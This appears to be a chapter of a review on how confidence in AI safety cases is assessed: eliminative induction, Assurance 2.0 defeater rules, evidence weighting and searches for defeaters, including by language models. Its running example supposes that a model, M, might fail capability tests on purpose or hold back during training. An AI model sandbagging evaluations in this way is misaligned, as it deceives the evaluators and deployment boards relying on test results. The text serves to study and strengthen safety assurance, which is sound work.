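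The stricter "OK" marker avoids this problem, but it rarely applies to an inference rule. It suits the rule that if every block of a program has run successfully, no block contains an egregious error, because that rule follows from the definition of "egregious error". Nothing in the argument about Model M follows by definition. The developer marked one doubt as eliminated because specialists found that every known way of performing T needs the skills tested, but this does not fully rule out the doubt, since M might perform T in a way the specialists do not know.

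Confirmation bias can therefore return at the ends of the branches, where the people who wrote the safety case decide that they have answered their own doubts. An outside reviewer can help here. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting defeaters, recommends recording why each one was dismissed so that reviewers can check the reasons.

Diemert and colleagues weaken the requirement that doubts be eliminated. They think complete elimination is often impossible, so they speak of resolving a doubt, which means reducing it to an acceptable level. Each of their inference rules specifies how much confidence a particular combination of evidence provides. For example, code inspection and unit tests provide moderate confidence that a sorting routine has no defect, and adding a formal proof would make the confidence high. This describes most evidence more accurately than labelling each doubt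 either open or eliminated. But it is hard to reconcile with counting eliminated doubts, because a doubt resolved with moderate confidence has no obvious place in i|n, and they say that how to combine such judgements still needs research.

### Doubts of unequal weight

Even with a good list of doubts and sound eliminations, removing a trivial doubt adds little confidence. Cohen rejected a universal count of tests passed, partly because some variables matter much more than others. He suggested, for example, that whether a bird is mating probably matters more to a generalisation about plumage than the temperature does. His own i|n was a rank, which can show that one hypothesis has better support than another of the same kind, but not how much better. Graydon points out that Goodenough and colleagues kept Cohen's notation but turned his rank into a count.

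Cohen's grade and the Baconian count can give very different results. Suppose evaluators agreed that tools were the most important variable for Model M. Because the developer has not tested M with tools, Cohen's grade would be 0|7, and the four eliminated doubts would add nothing until it did. The Baconian count would still be 4|7 if the developer had tested M with tools but forgotten to check the version number. But Cohen's approach requires an agreed order of importance, and Graydon doubts that safety engineers always have an empirical basis for one. It is hard to see how anyone could currently establish whether deliberate failure or missing tools matters more for M.

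Graydon shows how unequal defeaters can be by imagining two doubts about a software test report. One is that the engineers tested the wrong version of the software. The other is that random errors in computer memory corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. The second is possible but extremely unlikely, yet each adds one to the count.

Goodenough and colleagues argued in 2013 that a developer would leave out doubts of little consequence, just as it would leave out hazards that are extremely unlikely and would do little harm. They also assumed that developers would not choose their doubts so as to mislead, which is a strong assumption about a company that wants permission to deploy a product. Some practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had noticed that an author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which might make a case look stronger than it is. *Defeater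 Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters for similar reasons, and asks authors to record how severe each defeater is.

Honest authors can also produce different counts, as Goodenough and colleagues showed with their four-block program. The program has two paths, and the test covers one path and three blocks. An author who lists a doubt for each path gets 1|2, while one who lists a doubt for each block gets 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues concluded that nobody should compare counts from different arguments, and observed that one doubt remains in either case.

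Their better reply is that readers should look at the doubts still open and pay little attention to n. This deals with padding. If the developer added 94 trivial doubts to the Model M argument and eliminated them all, the count would rise from 4|7 to 98|101, but three doubts would still be open. The reply does not deal with doubts that an author could divide differently. Splitting the doubt about tools into separate doubts about a code interpreter, a web browser and a command line would raise the number of open doubts from three to five. The number of open doubts also does not show how serious they are.

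A board deciding whether to let engineers use M would learn more from reading the three open doubts than from any count of them. The count may help the developer track its progress through a fixed list, but the method does not depend on it. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems, used eliminative induction for a 2018 certification without putting numbers on its confidence. Grigorova and Maibaum, in *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, favour Baconian reasoning for judging the weight of evidence but would use other kinds of probability alongside it. Graydon allowed that an imperfect count might be useful, but knew of no study showing that its benefits outweighed the errors it might cause. He recommended renaming the count so that readers would not confuse it with Cohen's rank.

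### Whether a resolved doubt earns extra confidence

Researchers also disagree about what a developer gains by answering a doubt. Diemert and colleagues describe two positions. On the "deductive" view, resolving a defeater only returns the argument to where it stood before the doubt was raised. On the "defeasible reasoning" view, which Goodenough and colleagues hold, the developer deserves some credit for finding and answering the doubt. In the interviews, some practitioners thought that resolved defeaters added to confidence in a case, while others worried that leaving them in the final version would invite undue criticism from readers unfamiliar with the method.

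Both views can be right, because they can describe different readers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testing software affected the results by logging crashes as failures. Suppose also that the probability that M cannot perform T is 90% if this did not happen and 60% if it did. A reader who has never thought about crashes starts at 90% and drops to 87% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) on hearing of the doubt. The developer then repeats the runs, which restores this reader's confidence to 90%. A more experienced reader, who knows that testing software often goes wrong, starts at 87%, so the repeated runs raise their confidence to 90%.

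Reviewers of safety cases should be like the second reader, which is a reason to give some credit for resolving a doubt. But the amount of credit depends on how likely the doubt was and how much damage it would have done. If the doubt had been a one-in-a-billion chance of memory errors instead of the 10% chance of crashes, resolving it would have added too little confidence to notice. So the case for giving credit does not justify counting every resolved doubt equally.

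A thorough search for doubts can also provide evidence about the ones nobody has listed. If a capable outsider spends a month attacking the Model M argument and finds only minor problems, that is some reason to think no major ones remain. There is no such reason if the developer writes seven easy doubts and answers them in an afternoon, even though the finished diagrams might look much the same.

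### NASA's examination of numerical confidence

Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a safety case with more elaborate mathematics. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve such techniques for NASA, none of which was the Baconian count. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which calculate the probability of a claim from the probabilities of the things it depends on. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which separate disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. The last used weighted averages.

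Most of the proposals came with a worked example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway argued that one such example cannot show that a technique is trustworthy, but one implausible answer is a reason to doubt it. They first tried to reproduce each example to check that they understood the technique, then looked for a similar case in which it went wrong. They reproduced the examples for ten of the twelve techniques and found counterexamples to nine. Only two of the twelve had been empirically assessed at all. They concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

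In the study, the calculations mostly worked as their inventors described, but they still gave implausible answers when the inputs changed. Diemert and colleagues are mistaken, and understate the problem, when they summarise the study as having had "minimal success" in reproducing the examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give the newest response in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They previously calculated confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidence in each of its sub-claims, or by adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because confidence at the top of the tree was always very low and hardly depended on the shape of the argument. Multiplying is reasonable when a claim combines independent claims about separate harmful tasks, but it is a poor choice when two different kinds of evidence support the same claim, since the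 second should increase confidence. They now use different formulas for different kinds of steps, and show that the NASA counterexamples do not affect this new method.

Bloomfield and Rushby also defend the use of numbers in general. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. But they note that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on misleading numerical estimates although engineers had expressed serious concerns in words. They therefore calculate probabilities only after checking an argument's logic and examining its defeaters. That order is sensible, but Graydon and Holloway set a higher standard than avoiding known counterexamples. They wanted controlled experiments or historical studies to show that a technique gives better answers than the alternatives.

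## How Assurance 2.0 tests a positive argument against its defeaters

The core of Assurance 2.0 is a logical test that Bloomfield and Rushby apply before calculating any probabilities. The assurance case's author still argues that the system is safe, as in an ordinary claim tree, but each step must meet a stricter standard and the whole argument must withstand a deliberate search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed the method in *Assurance 2.0* after seeing ordinary assurance cases work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

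### Indefeasible confidence

In *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, Rushby explains the standard with an example from the philosophy of knowledge. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She would give up her reason for believing it if she learned that the clock had stopped. A justification is indefeasible if no new information would make the believer revise it.

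A developer could be in Alice's position. M may be unable to perform T, but if the tests were so hard that every model would fail them, the ten failures would justify the developer's belief no better than the stopped clock justified Alice's.

Nobody can check a justification against everything there is to know, so Rushby requires only that no information people can imagine would overturn it. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) put this into practice by requiring the developer to answer every reasonable objection well enough that no remaining credible doubt could reverse the decision to deploy. They intend this rule to give developers and reviewers a stopping point in the search for defeaters, which the practitioners interviewed by Diemert and colleagues found missing. It is only a loose stopping point, because people with less imagination or less knowledge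 of the field will run out of credible doubts sooner.

### Argument blocks and side claims

Bloomfield and Rushby object that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt. They want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In a deductive step, true premises guarantee the conclusion. But the premises need only be plausible, so the conclusion is only plausible too.

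To make this manageable, authors build the argument from five kinds of step, called blocks:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "M is safe to use" might become a limit on the yearly chance of a serious accident.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as one claim for each harmful task.
- Substitution replaces a claim with a related one that is easier to examine, as when a developer uses proxy tests in place of T.
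- Calculation works out a figure in the upper claim from figures in the claims below it.
- Evidence incorporation links an item of evidence to a claim about what somebody measured.

Most blocks also have a side claim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. The sub-claims and the side claim together must imply the claim above them. A side claim is logically just another premise, but authors draw it to one side so that reviewers can see its purpose.

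*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a hypothetical argument about cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its model offline. Claims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and switching off the model support this one, but they guarantee the seven-day limit only with a side claim that each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Stating that assumption lets a reviewer ask how long the handovers take.

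With side claims, the Model M case might look like this:

- Top claim: M is safe for the developer's engineers to use.
  - Side claim about harms: T is the only serious harm that M could do in this setting. (Evidence: a hazard analysis.)
  - Inability claim: M cannot perform T.
    - Side claim about the tests: a model that could perform T would have passed at least one of the ten tests. (Evidence: a review by specialists.)
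    - Results claim: M failed all ten tests. (Evidence: the test report.)

The side claim about harms fills a gap in the original tree, and the one about the tests replaces the old proxy claim. The proxy claim did not make the step deductive, because M could still have failed on purpose. The new wording rules that out, so the inability claim now follows from the two claims beneath it.

An author can make any step deductive by adding a side claim that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Rushby anticipates the objection that this only moves the doubt into the side claim, and answers it with the example of hazard analysis. An argument that deals with each known hazard has a gap of unknown size, because there may be other hazards. If the author adds the claim that analysts have found all the hazards, reviewers can ask for and weigh evidence of how the analysts worked, how careful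 they were and how well their method has performed in the past.

Rushby's answer is good where such evidence exists. Hazard analysis has a long record in aviation, but people have much less experience showing that a set of tests would catch any model capable of a given harmful task. Another side claim from Barrett and colleagues, only one sentence long, has to justify the inference that an AI-enabled attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days, given that no past attack of a new type has done more. Adding the side claim does not strengthen this inference, but it lets a reviewer see where nearly all of the uncertainty lies.

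Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that specialists develop such justifications separately, as "theories", instead of having authors improvise them inside each case. Other specialists can then review the theories, and several safety cases can reuse them. For instance, a theory of capability testing could set out when failing a set of proxy tests shows that a model lacks an ability. Each developer would then have to show only that the theory applied to its own model and tests.

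### How a node becomes true, unsupported or false

Bloomfield and colleagues give rules for working out the status of every claim in such a tree, including trees with defeaters. A claim can be true, false or unsupported, and "unsupported" means that the argument has not established it either way. The main rules are:

- A claim about what somebody measured is true if the evidence is present.
- An assumption is true if the author has marked it as one and justified it. Any other claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
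- A claim that rests on other claims is true if its sub-claims and side claim are all true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- A defeater that is true or unsupported makes the claim it attacks unsupported, whatever else supports that claim. A false defeater has no effect.

A defeater that points to an item of evidence or an argument step affects the claim directly above that item or step. A defeater that nobody has investigated is unsupported because it has nothing beneath it, but even an unsupported defeater blocks the claim it attacks.

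A false claim in the tree does not make the claim above it false. Suppose M had passed one test, making the results claim false. The inability claim would then be unsupported but not false, since M might have passed an easy test and still be unable to perform T. Concluding that a claim is false because an argument for it has failed is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. A claim counts as false only if evidence strongly contradicts it or somebody establishes its exact negation.

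### Model M with a defeater open, then refuted

Suppose the developer has dealt with the doubts about tools and fine-tuning, and a reviewer then attaches one more defeater, "M failed the tests on purpose", to the side claim about the tests. Nobody has investigated this defeater, so it is unsupported. That makes the side claim unsupported, which in turn leaves the inability claim and then the top claim unsupported.

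The developer responds by training M on similar tasks, and M's scores do not jump. The developer then attaches a second-level defeater, "M did not fail the tests on purpose", to the reviewer's defeater. This second-level defeater rests on the training results and on a further side claim that the training would have exposed any deliberate failure. If both are true, it is true, the reviewer's defeater is false, and the claims above become true again.

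| Node | With the defeater open | With the defeater refuted |
|---|---|---|
| M did not fail on purpose (second-level defeater) | Not yet added | True |
| M failed on purpose (first-level defeater) | Unsupported | False |
| A model that could perform T would have passed at least one test | Unsupported | True |
| M failed all ten tests | True | True |
| M cannot perform T | Unsupported | True |
| T is the only serious harm | True | True |
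| M is safe for the developer's engineers to use | Unsupported | True |

A reviewer who returns to the case should first check the claim that training would have exposed deliberate failure, because the top claim now depends on it. If M could also have held back during training, that claim is wrong. Attaching this doubt to the claim about training would make the second-level defeater unsupported, and the top claim would become unsupported again.

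The wording of the second-level defeater matters. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' detailed rules, an ordinary defeater can only make its target unsupported, and an unsupported first-level defeater still blocks the main argument. The developer in the example succeeded because it established the exact negation of the reviewer's claim. At one point, though, Bloomfield and colleagues write as if any well-supported second-level defeater refutes the one above it.

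Bloomfield and Rushby admit that fully refuting a defeater can be tedious. Once people are satisfied that it is mistaken, they may leave the refutation incomplete, explain why, and manually mark the defeater as addressed. This is sensible, but a reader then has to check whether a defeater was marked as addressed under the rules or by someone's judgment. As of May 2024, Clarissa, the project's software, did not yet implement the rules for false claims.

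### Exact and exploratory defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues call a defeater exact if it precisely negates the claim or defeater it points to and that target has no supporting argument of its own. Whether an exact defeater is true or false, its target has the opposite value. The software does not check whether one English sentence negates another, so the user has to declare when one does.

All other defeaters are exploratory. They record doubts about the main argument without becoming steps in it, and are meant to improve it. In one worked example, an electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. The defeater is that these three claims are not enough, since any of the parts might work now but fail soon. The bulb turns out to be a long-lasting LED, which rules out one possibility, but nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring.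 The defeater therefore remains unsupported, and so does the claim that the light works. The electrician should rewrite the argument to cover the future as well as the present.

An exact defeater can also express an eliminative argument. The author attaches "M can perform T" to the inability claim, lists beneath it the ways it could be true, and tries to refute each one. This list needs a different kind of decomposition, because M can perform T if any one item is true.

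Taken literally, though, the rules do not let the author conclude that M cannot perform T. If any item is true, "M can perform T" is true, but if every item is false, the claim is merely unsupported, which is logically correct because the list may be incomplete. Bloomfield and colleagues note that falsity could pass upward if the items together were equivalent to the claim above them, but their software does not interpret the claims well enough to check this. They advise the author to add another exact defeater instead. In practice, the author would have to argue directly that M has no way of performing T, and support that with a claim that the list is complete. An eliminative argument therefore needs the same completeness premise here as in its own notation.

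GSN leaves more of this to the reader. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it has no status between true and refuted, does not formally separate exact from exploratory challenges, and leaves the spread of defeat as "a matter for expert judgement". Two GSN reviewers could agree that M may have failed on purpose and still disagree about whether the top claim stands, whereas under the rules of Assurance 2.0 they would reach the same answer.

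### Weighing the evidence

The results claim counts as true as soon as the developer attaches the test report, but it only covers what somebody measured. It doesn't establish that the measurement supports anything useful. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a problem from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because these figures came only from planes that had survived, they showed where a plane could take damage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended adding armour where the returning planes had fewer holes, although the figures had seemed to favour armouring the fuselage.

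Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence with confirmation measures, because the probability of a claim given the evidence can be high merely because the claim was probable to begin with. Several of these measures compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, P(E|C), with how probable it would be if the claim were false, P(E|not C).

Let C be the claim that M cannot perform T, and let E be the ten failed tests. Suppose a model would have a 0.95 chance of failing all ten if it could not perform T, and a 0.40 chance if it could. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.40, so the failures are about 2.4 times as probable if M lacks the ability. I. J. Good took the logarithm of this ratio, so that evidence scores zero if it is equally probable whether or not C is true. Another measure, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, divides the difference between the two probabilities by their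 sum. Here it gives (0.95 − 0.40)/(0.95 + 0.40), or about 0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A reviewer might then point out that the tests may be too hard for any model, including one that could perform T. If this raises the chance that such a model would fail all ten to 0.80, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2 and the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure to about 0.09. The same test report then provides almost no evidence about whether M can perform T.

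Someone who looked only at the final probability could miss this. If the developer was already 90% confident that M could not perform T, ten failures on the better tests would raise its confidence to about 96%. Ten failures on the overly hard tests would raise it to about 91%, which still sounds reassuring even though the tests added only one percentage point.

Even the better tests fall well short of what the deductive argument requires. Its side claim about the tests is that a model able to perform T would have passed at least one of them, which is not credible if such a model has a 0.40 chance of failing them all. The developer would need to bring that chance close to zero. It could estimate the chance by giving the tests to people or models known to be capable of T, whose failure would show that the tests are too hard.

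The same mathematics shows why more tests of the same kind add little. New evidence multiplies confidence in a claim C by P(E2|C and E1)/P(E2|E1), where E1 is the old evidence and E2 the new. The numerator cannot exceed 1. If, after ten failures, people are 95% sure that M will fail ten more similar tests, those failures can multiply confidence by at most 1/0.95, an increase of about 5%. A different kind of test, which people are only 80% sure M will fail, could raise it by up to 25%. Cohen reached a similar conclusion about repeated experiments without using probabilities.

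The useful claim counts as true if the measure is strongly positive, unsupported if it is near zero, and false if it is strongly negative. On the figures above, the hard tests would leave the claim unsupported. It is unclear whether a ratio of 2.4 is enough, because Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold. As Barrett and colleagues observe, practitioners have to choose their own, presumably according to how dangerous the system is.

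The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues tried polling 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, in various expert roles over several rounds. The panel was better calibrated than forecasters on the website Metaculus on 100 general forecasting questions, but 50 copies of one model may well make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend using the measures informally, with judgements such as "low" and "high". Informal judgements would have been enough for the Model M tests, since the important step was to ask whether an able model would have failed them too.

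### When a developer may accept a doubt

A case can be indefeasible and still contain residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby base the decision to accept one on risk, meaning the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its cost, and sort doubts into three grades:

- A significant doubt poses a risk above the acceptable threshold by itself. The developer may not accept it, and has to eliminate it or reduce it.
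- A minor doubt is below the threshold by itself, but many of them together might exceed it. Ten might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.
- A negligible doubt stays below the threshold even in combination with others of its kind.

A finished case may contain negligible doubts, along with minor ones whose combined risk stays below a threshold. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby leave the threshold and the risk estimates to expert judgement.

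Barrett and colleagues applied this rule to the claim that monitoring would detect every new type of cyberattack within a day. They thought a defeater against it would probably succeed, since attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. If that doubt is significant and the developer cannot remove it, the case fails. To continue with their example, they had to suppose that the remaining doubt was minor and concerned the speed of detection. In the Model M case, the developer could not make the doubt about deliberate failure acceptable just by explaining it in writing. That doubt would be significant, because if M did fail on purpose, the main evidence for its inability would be worthless.

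Under the assessment rules, an accepted defeater counts as false, just like a refuted one. A top claim marked "true" may therefore depend on doubts that somebody chose to tolerate, so a board should ask for a list of the accepted defeaters.

### Silence as assent

The rules also treat every argument step and item of evidence as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. If nobody notices that the testing software logged crashes as failures, the claim that M failed all ten tests is still marked true. A node without defeaters has the same status whether three specialists examined it for a week or nobody opened it. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to combat confirmation bias, because the reviewers least inclined to doubt an argument will attach the fewest defeaters and so make it look strongest.

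Bloomfield and colleagues chose this default after considering having reviewers tick each step they found sound. They preferred defeaters because a defeater can record what is wrong and contain the argument about it. Using defeaters also lets one set of rules deal with both the structure of the argument and doubts about its content. Neither reason justifies leaving agreement unrecorded, though both are good reasons for recording disagreement as a defeater.

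Other parts of the method help a little. Authors must justify every step in writing, and the software lets users mark evidence as accepted once they judge it weighty enough. Bloomfield and Rushby also want evaluators to finish by signing a "sentencing statement" declaring that they understand the system, have actively explored doubts and have considered their own biases. This makes somebody answerable for the case as a whole, though not for having read any particular node. A tool could easily record who examined each node and when, alongside any defeaters.

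Software can check some of the nodes that people pass over. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) describe a method in which a case's author records each claim as an object with a property in an environment. A program then translates the case into logical rules and looks for inconsistencies and gaps. The program might catch the change in the meaning of "use" described earlier, provided the author recorded supervised and unsupervised use as different environments. It would not detect that a test was too hard.

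### Whether arguments about trained models can meet the standard

Nobody designed M's abilities the way engineers design a conventional program. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a safety case can only set out reasons for confidence that already exist in a system's design, and that it may be infeasible to find such reasons for a system based on machine learning. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they describe the traditional requirement for near-complete understanding of critical components as infeasible for AI. An inability argument rests mostly on tests, but they add in the 2025 revision that testing alone is not enough when a decision calls for very high confidence.

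Barrett and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they calculated how sure they would need to be of each component in a seven-component fragment of their cyberattack argument to have 95% confidence in the top claim. The answer was 99.3%. They doubted that anyone could be so sure about matters such as whether executives would take a model offline in an emergency, given what it would cost them. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, so several separate arguments for the same claim could make the target easier to reach. But a complete safety case has far more than seven components, which would make it harder.

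Bloomfield and Rushby reply in part that the standard allows exceptions. An author who cannot make a step deductive can add a side claim that reads only "something missing here" and leave it unsupported as a reminder. If the gap turns out to be small, the developer may accept it as a residual doubt. The gap between failing ten tests and being unable to perform T is not small, so the top claim might have to stay unsupported. That could be a fair verdict on the argument, but if the method gave the same verdict for every frontier model, it would not help a board choose between them.

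Their more ambitious reply is that developers should argue for a different claim. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want to focus on the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They take a similar view of self-driving cars. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that nobody can assure the accuracy of the picture of the world that a car's machine-learned perception system builds. One option is to place the untrusted component inside a system that does not need to rely on it much.

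For Model M, the developer could run the model in an isolated environment without access to anything that T requires, and argue that the isolation works. Because people designed the isolation, the developer could use its design to support the side claims. This seems more promising than perfecting the inability argument, but M may be much less useful to engineers without that access. Isolation also would not help if T consisted of giving dangerous advice to the user, since M could do that from inside the environment.

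### What tracing a doubt upward shows

Tracing a doubt upward shows a reviewer which claims it affects. In the Model M case, the doubt about deliberate failure affects the inability claim and the top claim, but not the results claim or the list of harms. Reviewers who attach the same defeater to the same node will get the same result, and software can produce it immediately, even in a tree with hundreds of nodes.

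The rules do not show how much a doubt matters. Because the main argument needs all its claims, one open defeater anywhere in it leaves the top claim unsupported. A corrupt log from one of the ten tests would have the same effect on the top claim as the possibility that M failed all ten on purpose, even if the other nine tests covered the same skills. A defeater that consisted only of the words "I think there is something wrong here" would also have this effect, because the rules do not depend on a defeater's content. People have to judge whether a defeater is relevant to the node.

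Tracing can also overstate a doubt's effect when more than one argument supports a claim. Suppose the developer supports the top claim with a second argument, that its monitoring would stop M before M could complete T. Either argument might be enough, but Bloomfield and colleagues treat alternative arguments as if both were necessary, because otherwise a developer could finish one and neglect the other. A doubt about the tests would therefore leave the top claim unsupported even if the argument about monitoring were excellent.

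Bloomfield and colleagues accept these limits because they expect open defeaters to be temporary. They want the rules to direct attention to the parts of a case that need work, and they say any rule for spreading doubt would be open to dispute. For example, a flaw near the top of a tree might also cast doubt on everything beneath it, if the author has argued for the wrong claim throughout. Knowing which parts need work may be enough for a developer who is still revising the argument. But a board that has to decide while defeaters are still open also needs someone to judge how likely each one is to be right and whether it would change the decision.

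## How reviewers and language models search for defeaters

The rules for tracing a defeater through a tree help only once somebody has thought of the defeater. A notation with a special box for undercutting defeaters may prompt a reviewer of the Model M case to ask how the tests could mislead, but the reviewer still has to think of deliberate failure. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* notes that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will identify every relevant defeater.

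Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) report in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* that some organisations do a single round of defeater analysis, while others return to the riskiest parts of the case for a deeper look. Neither approach has an agreed stopping point, which was one of the difficulties practitioners described to Diemert and colleagues.

### How people search

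If the author has written out side claims, a reviewer can ask what would make each one false. One side claim in the Model M case is that a model able to perform T would have passed at least one of the ten tests. The reviewer might ask whether such a model could have run out of time, misread the instructions or refused to try. This method ensures that the reviewer considers every side claim, but a reviewer who works only from the author's claims will tend to miss whatever the author missed.

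Reviewers can use lists of common fallacies to find questions that do not depend on the author. Greenwell and three colleagues published such a list for safety arguments in 2006, and Gohar and colleagues reproduce its 18 types in three groups. In a fallacy of relevance, the reason given has little to do with the claim. In a fallacy of acceptability, the premises should not be accepted, as when an argument assumes its own conclusion. In a fallacy of sufficiency, there is too little evidence for the claim. One example is the argument from ignorance, which a developer would make by claiming that M cannot perform T because nobody has seen M do it.

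Fallacy labels can be hard to apply. Gohar and colleagues illustrate the gambler's fallacy with the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. That looks more like a hasty generalisation, since 100 good flights are some evidence of safety, though not enough. The label matters little as long as the reviewer notices the weakness.

When several people review a case, they should write down their doubts before they discuss it, because the first person to speak may influence what everyone else raises. Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws nobody has found, using a method ecologists developed to estimate animal populations. Suppose one reviewer of the Model M case records ten real flaws, another records eight, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the flaws the first reviewer recorded. If the second reviewer also found 40%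 of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total (8 ÷ 0.4). The two lists contain 14 different flaws, so about six remain unfound.

This estimate is probably the closest reviewers will get to a rule for when to stop searching, but it assumes that they work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers will find the obvious flaws, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

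A reviewer can also write a counter-case, which is a structured argument that the safety case fails. For Model M, the reviewer would try to make the best argument that letting engineers use M will lead to serious harm. This forces the reviewer to connect doubts that might look minor at separate nodes. For example, the developer tested M without tools, engineers will give it tools, and nobody plans to monitor what it does with them. A reviewer who does not believe the counter-case may make only a token effort and stop at the first objection that sounds respectable.

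Outsiders have less reason to protect the argument, but they usually know less about the system. Yu and colleagues explain that authors often assume reviewers share their knowledge. Reviewers then have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, and may comment on its presentation instead of its reasoning. An outside challenger to the Model M case would therefore need time, the underlying documents and preferably access to M.

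### A taxonomy of published defeaters

Gohar and colleagues wanted to give reviewers a checklist based on defeaters that people had already found. They searched for safety arguments published between 2004 and 2024, but many of the papers they found did not mention defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on drones. Two of the researchers independently sorted the defeaters into themes, which they then merged into seven categories. The table gives the number of sub-types in each category, with an example adapted from their drone cases and an invented equivalent for Model M.

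| Category | Sub-types | Drone example | Possible equivalent for Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | 18 | Two one-minute flights show that the battery will last for eight minutes | Failing ten short tests shows that M cannot perform a long task |
| Context of use | 5 | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission | An engineer gives M a tool that company rules forbid |
| Validity of evidence | 4 | Wind tests left out turbulence | Capability tests left out software tools |
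| Requirements | 5 | The diagnostics do not check the communications system | The developer's list of harmful tasks leaves one out |
| Structure of the system | 2 | The transmitter has no backup | A single monitor watches everything M does |
| Adversaries | 1 | Somebody jams the radio signal | An engineer sets out to misuse M |
| Uncertainty | 3 | Something unforeseen confuses the obstacle detector | M has an ability that nobody thought to test |

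The numbers count kinds of defeater, not how often each kind occurred, so they do not show which defeaters are common. Six arguments would be too few to show that anyway. The categories also come from physical machines controlled by software. The only adversarial sub-type is malicious intent, illustrated by the jammed radio, and a model that fails its own tests on purpose would not fit well.

Many of the examples also describe hazards to the drone rather than doubts about the argument. In their talk reviewing the field, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) noticed the same tendency in other published defeaters, such as power failures. They asked whether searching for defeaters adds to the safety analysis that engineers already do or merely replaces it, and at what cost. If an argument already deals with power failures, mentioning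 one is no objection to it. A reviewer could list many such failures without checking whether the argument's steps are sound.

Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories might limit reviewers' creativity, and they left user studies of the taxonomy to future work. Reviewers would be sensible to search freely before consulting the taxonomy.

### What makes a generated defeater useful

A language model can produce dozens of defeaters in minutes, and each can be useful in several ways that are easy to confuse:

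- It is plausible if an informed reader would agree that it deserves an answer.
- It is new if nobody working on the case had already recorded it.
- It is correct if investigation sustains it.
- It is important if, being correct, it would change the decision.

To show that a language model helps reviewers find more real flaws, a study has to measure whether the doubts the model generates are both new and correct. A board will mostly care about those that are also important. Pointing out a corrupt log from one of several overlapping tests is correct but hardly matters. The possibility that the tested system failed deliberately would matter a great deal, but specialists already know to raise it.

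### Early studies with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, six of which proposed using models to generate defeaters. Some of the studies quizzed models. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, such as what kinds of defeater exist, and averaged 1.40 on a scale where 1 is totally correct and 5 is incorrect. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers to such quizzes are in manuals on the internet. A good score shows that a model knows the notation but doesn't measure whether it can find a flaw.

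Other studies checked whether a model could reproduce defeaters that people had already written. Khakzad Shahandashti (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, gave GPT-4 Turbo nine fragments of safety cases, eight from the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one from air traffic control. The prompts included a worked example, background on the system, both, or neither. Two assessors rated how reasonable the model's defeaters were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average was 4.72 with neither, and the best result was 2.94, with only the example.

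Khakzad Shahandashti also measured how closely the model's defeaters resembled the human ones in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The prompts that scored 4.72 and 2.94 for reasonableness scored 0.63 and 0.64 for resemblance. A defeater could therefore be much like an engineer's and still make little sense. Only two of the 20 human defeaters were undercutting, so the experiment also provided little evidence about the kind of doubt that matters most for the Model M tests.

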